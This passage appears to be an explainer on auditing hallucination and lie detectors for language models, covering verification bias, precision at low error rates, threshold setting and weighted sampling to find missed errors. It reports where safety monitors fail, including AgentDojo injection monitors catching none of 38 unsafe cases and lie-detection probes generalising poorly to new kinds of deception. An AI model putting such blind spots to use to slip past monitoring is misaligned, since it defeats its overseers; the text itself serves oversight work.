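A failure of SCAR is harder to notice. Suppose the detector catches 95% of obvious errors and 65% of subtle ones, and users and staff have confirmed 450 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, as in the earlier example. The detector flags 92% of the confirmed cases, which the developer reports as its catch rate, and 16.2% of the unchecked answers. Even with the right π, the formula then gives a false-positive rate of 2%. The true catch rate is 80%, and the true false-positive rate is 5%. The version for judges fails if the judge and the detector tend to make the same mistakes, which is how detectors in TRIVIA+ came to score above 0.9 on a judge's labels.

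### Verification bias

Once a detector is in use, its own alarms usually determine what people check. Medicine has the same problem, because doctors mostly order a biopsy after an abnormal scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
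|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But one in eight biopsied patients with a normal scan had the disease, which suggests about 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans. The 100 patients with abnormal scans should include about 67 cases, so the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117, or 57%. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction in 1983. It is equivalent to weighting each biopsied patient by one over the share of patients with the same scan result who were biopsied.

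Suppose staff check 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged answers and 80 of the 8,000 unflagged ones. On average, they find 800 hallucinations and 200 truthful answers in the flagged group, and 4 hallucinations and 76 truthful answers in the unflagged group. Without weighting, the catch rate appears to be 99.5% (800 out of 804) and the false-positive rate 72% (200 out of 276). Weighting each checked answer by 2 if it was flagged and by 100 if it wasn't gives the correct catch rate of 80% (1,600 out of 2,000) and false-positive rate of 5% (400 out of 8,000).

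The correction assumes that within each group, whether an answer gets checked does not depend on whether it is true. If staff pick the 80 unflagged answers to check because those answers look suspicious, the estimate of missed hallucinations will be too high. When several detectors can prompt a check, each combination of their results needs its own weight. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the method for three medical tests.

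Weighting also makes the result depend on a handful of verdicts. Finding 2 missed hallucinations instead of 4 would raise the estimated catch rate from 80% to 89%, and finding 6 would lower it to 73%. Chance alone could easily produce either count. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10%, mostly those with high test scores, had their results verified. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, about the same spread as in a fully verified study of 100 people.

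Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) encountered verification bias when they evaluated an LLM judge in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered cardiology questions, and GPT-4.1 mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 flagged claims and found that 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Because they audited only flagged claims, the judge's four search settings together were bound to catch all 59 distinct hallucinations in the audit, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

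They therefore had a physician review 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. From a sample of 300 accepted claims, they took all 11 that a second judge disputed and 89 of the other 289. The physician found 3 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. Weighting by group size gives

(11/300) × 3/11 + (289/300) × 2/89 = 3.2%

The unweighted figure is 5%, which is 1.6 times as high, although the paper says that simple pooling would overstate the rate about threefold. A 3.2% rate across all 14,274 accepted claims implies about 452 missed errors (95% interval 95 to 963). The judge caught 284 errors, so its catch rate would be about 39% (interval 23% to 75%). The abstract reports that only 1.7% of final answers still contained genuine errors, but that figure counts only errors the judge was still flagging. The missed errors would average about one for every four answers.

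### What an alarm means at different hallucination rates

Correct error rates still don't determine how often an alarm is right. With a hallucination rate of π,

precision = π · γ / [π · γ + (1 − π) · η]

These are the results for 10,000 answers and the same detector, with γ = 0.80 and η = 0.05:

| Hallucination rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
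| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

To keep a precision of 80% at a hallucination rate of 2%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%. Better language models make this precision harder to maintain, because a lower hallucination rate π reduces the precision of an unchanged detector.

Benchmarks hide the effect because their designers choose π. *HalluPeer* (2026), for example, inserts an adjustable number of false statements into peer reviews of scientific papers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) recalculated the precision of detectors meant to flag AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of cases its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Precision also depended on which harmless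 cases were in the test, because the detectors flagged some kinds much more often than others. A truthfulness detector will similarly look more precise if the test leaves out correct answers to hard questions.

A detector can also learn the wrong hallucination rate from its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a detector trained on data in which 96% of examples contain hallucinations. The detector predicted far too many hallucinations on question-answering data where they were less common. Another detector, trained on summaries with few hallucinations, predicted too few.

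### Choosing a threshold

The usual way to limit false alarms is to score a set of verified truthful outputs and pick the threshold that only 5% of them exceed. This works if those outputs resemble the truthful outputs the detector will score in use.

In the running example, 7,000 of the 8,000 truthful answers are on everyday topics and 1,000 are on specialist ones. Suppose scores are normally distributed and truthful specialist answers score 1.4 standard deviations higher on average than truthful everyday ones. If staff verified only everyday answers, a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate on those would flag 40% of the truthful specialist answers, making the overall false-positive rate 9.4%. If staff had also verified a few specialist answers, the developer could give those answers more weight. Ulichney and Coston multiply two weights, one for how much more common an output's features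 are in use than in the test data, and one for how rarely people check such outputs. These weights rely on the earlier assumption about how people choose what to check, and also on outputs with the same features being false equally often in use and in the test data. The data can't confirm either assumption.

Using unchecked answers as stand-ins for truthful ones causes the opposite error. A threshold that flags 5% of the unchecked answers has a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, because most of the answers it flags are hallucinated. If scores are normally distributed, a detector that could catch 80% of hallucinations at a 5% false-positive rate would catch only 31% at this threshold. The developer should instead choose the threshold at which the corrected rate η is 5%, which here means flagging 16.8% of the unchecked answers.

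A developer needs enough verified labels to set a reliable threshold. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m randomly chosen truthful outputs. More than 5% of all truthful outputs can exceed that score only if all m came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. This probability falls below 5% at m = 59. Keeping it below 5% takes 29 truthful outputs if the limit on false alarms is 10% of truthful outputs, and 299 if the limit is 1%.

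Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this kind of rule to probes that monitor language models and AI agents. The false alarm rates on new data were sometimes well below their targets and sometimes well above them. On a test of whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.957. Its threshold, set for at most 5% false alarms, produced only 0.7% on new data and caught 64% of the high-stakes prompts. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in their data, thresholds set for at most 10% produced 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates that a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the new cases probably differed from the ones used to set the threshold. One AgentDojo monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe behavior at its 5% threshold.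 Another setting had only 23 independent safe cases, so Gao set no threshold for it.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. If a detector separately scores ten names and dates in a truthful answer, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty items it is 64%. If users see a warning on the whole answer, the developer should set the threshold using the highest score in each truthful answer.

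### Combining cheap labels with verified ones

Verified labels are expensive, so audits often combine them with an LLM judge's verdicts on every output. The simplest method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, corrects the share J of outputs that the judge flags. With the error rates ρ₁ and ρ₀ for hallucinated and truthful outputs,

π = (J − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

For the judge that misses 20% and wrongly flags 5%, J = 0.20 gives π = 0.20. If J rises to 0.26 the next month, π rises to 0.28. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula and its error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a way to allocate the verified labels that narrows the confidence interval.

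*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak because the divisor is small. For this judge, an error of one percentage point in ρ₀ moves the estimate by about one point. For a judge that misses 75% and wrongly flags 4%, the same error moves the estimate by almost four points. Having too few verified labels can also make the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audits recommendations of items missing from a catalog, one of the judge's error rates was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative.

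More labels reduce only chance error. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger verified sample would narrow the interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same on the audited outputs as in the verified sample.

Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption by verifying a random sample of the audited outputs themselves. Let h be the share of the sample that staff find hallucinated and j the share of the same sample that the judge flags. The estimate is

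π̂ = h + λ · (J − j)

Suppose staff check 200 answers and find 36 hallucinated, so h = 0.18. The judge flags 34 of the 200 (17%) but 20% of all answers, so the sample contains slightly too few flagged answers. With λ = 1 the estimate is 0.21, which is the doubly robust estimate from earlier for the case where every output is equally likely to be checked. With λ = 0.75 the estimate is 0.20.

The value of λ affects only the precision of the estimate. With 200 checks and no judge, the 95% margin is ±5.5 percentage points. The better judge reduces it to ±3.9 with λ = 1 and ±3.7 with the best value, 0.75. Reaching ±3.7 without a judge would take more than 200 extra checks. With the weaker judge, λ = 1 gives ±5.7, which is worse than ignoring its labels, and the best value reduces the margin only to ±5.3.

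This method works even if the judge's errors depend on topic or length, since it measures the average disagreement directly. But it needs a separate verified sample for each new language model. The error rates used in Rogan and Gladen's method can be reused for another model if the judge makes the same kinds of error on it.

### Finding the misses

Both methods estimate the hallucination rate, but auditing the detector requires finding the hallucinations it misses, and random checks find very few of these. At a hallucination rate of 2%, the detector misses 40 hallucinations among the 10,000 answers. A random check of 200 answers would find 0.8 of them on average and have a 45% chance of finding none.

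*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that the usual alternative, checking only what the labeler flagged, can miss serious errors. A language model with 7 billion parameters labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of the non-remote postings, and a check of its precision would have found almost no errors. But it missed 55% of the remote postings, especially long ones for better-paid jobs. As a result, a regression on its labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

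The model missed about 2,600 postings in the whole dataset, and a simple random sample of 200 would include about 15 of them, so Farahat's claim that such a sample contains almost no misses is too strong. The claim is closer to the truth in the tenth of postings where remote work is rarest, which is the case that rare hallucinations resemble. There the model missed 44 of 3,562 postings, so a sample of 200 would include two or three misses.

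Farahat's remedy is to divide the records into groups, check some flagged and some unflagged records in each, and weight the verdicts. The groups with the most hidden positives get more checks, and the number of extra checks matters. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,350 unflagged answers scored just below the threshold and contain 30 of the 40 misses. The table compares three ways to divide 400 checks among the unflagged answers.

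| Checks among the 1,000 | Checks among the other 8,350 | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated 40 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (simple random sample) | 357 | 1.7 | 30 |
| 300 | 100 | 9.1 | 30 |
| 150 | 250 | 4.8 | 22 |

The second plan finds the most misses but estimates their total no better than a random sample does. A single miss found among the 8,350 would count as 84 misses, so that group's few checks account for most of the error. In the LinkedIn audit, one reading could represent 300 records. The second plan is still the better choice for a developer who wants more hallucinations to train on. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines groups like these with weighted sampling inside each one, so that a poorly calibrated score does less harm.

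Claims can also be grouped by whether judges disagree about them. In Masimov and colleagues' study, 27% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest.

Auditors should not see the detector's score or the judge's verdict while they work. When a person read the LinkedIn postings with the salary visible, their decisions about whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, although Farahat calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive. Auditors also miss some violations, so they need to check more records to rule out a given violation rate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 records with no violations found by a perfect checker, about 75 if people notice only 80%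 of violations, and about 120 for an automated scanner that notices half.

### How much data and access a lie-detection audit needs

Outside auditors may also lack access to the model's activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much such access helps detect lies, compared with more data or a larger probe. They used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right, so ordinary hallucinations did not count.

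The auditor's probe saw either the text alone, the text with a summary of the token probabilities, or both of these plus hidden states from one or more layers. Training sets ranged from 100 to 3,000 labeled transcripts. These are average AUROCs on new statements:

| Labeled transcripts | Hidden layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

The single layer in the table is the one closest to the output. It added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. Access therefore helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data, but how much it helped varied by model. Probes using only text reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added much more for Mistral.

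These gains mostly apply to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With all the data and every layer, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on three others. On one of these, where a model picks a wrong answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie whenever the probe could read hidden states. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe partly learns to recognize the instruction to deceive. An auditor with a limited budget would probably do better to collect examples of several kinds of lie than thousands of examples of one kind.

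The study's charts show the best of 64 runs, selected on the test set, so they are optimistic. The study also measures AUROC, so it doesn't establish how many transcripts an auditor needs to certify a low false-alarm rate.

### What an overseer should ask to see

Published results often leave out what an overseer needs. Moustafa and colleagues, for instance, report AUROC and the catch rate at a default threshold of 0.5, and Moustafa and colleagues leave strict limits on false alarms to future work. Before relying on a detector's alarms, an overseer should ask for:

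- **The catch rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use**, measured on outputs that played no part in choosing it, with confidence intervals.
- **The number of unflagged outputs that people checked, how they chose them, and how many misses they found.** Finding no misses in 300 random checks sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with a miss in 1% of unflagged outputs. If the detector caught 160 hallucinations and left 9,350 answers unflagged, there could be 94 misses, which would make the catch rate only 63%.
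- **The expected number of alarms per day and the share that will be right**, at the hallucination rate of the real system. If staff can read only 100 of 650 alarms, the detector's effective catch rate is far below 80%.
- **Separate results for each important kind of output**, including some kinds that were absent from training. At the 5% threshold on AgentDojo, all of the correct alarms came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 3% overall.
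- **A date and a model version for every figure**, and a schedule for checking new random samples after the model or its users change.

A developer who can't supply these figures may still have a useful detector. Staff can read the highest-scoring outputs first, which only requires the detector to rank outputs reasonably well, but they shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that an output is true.
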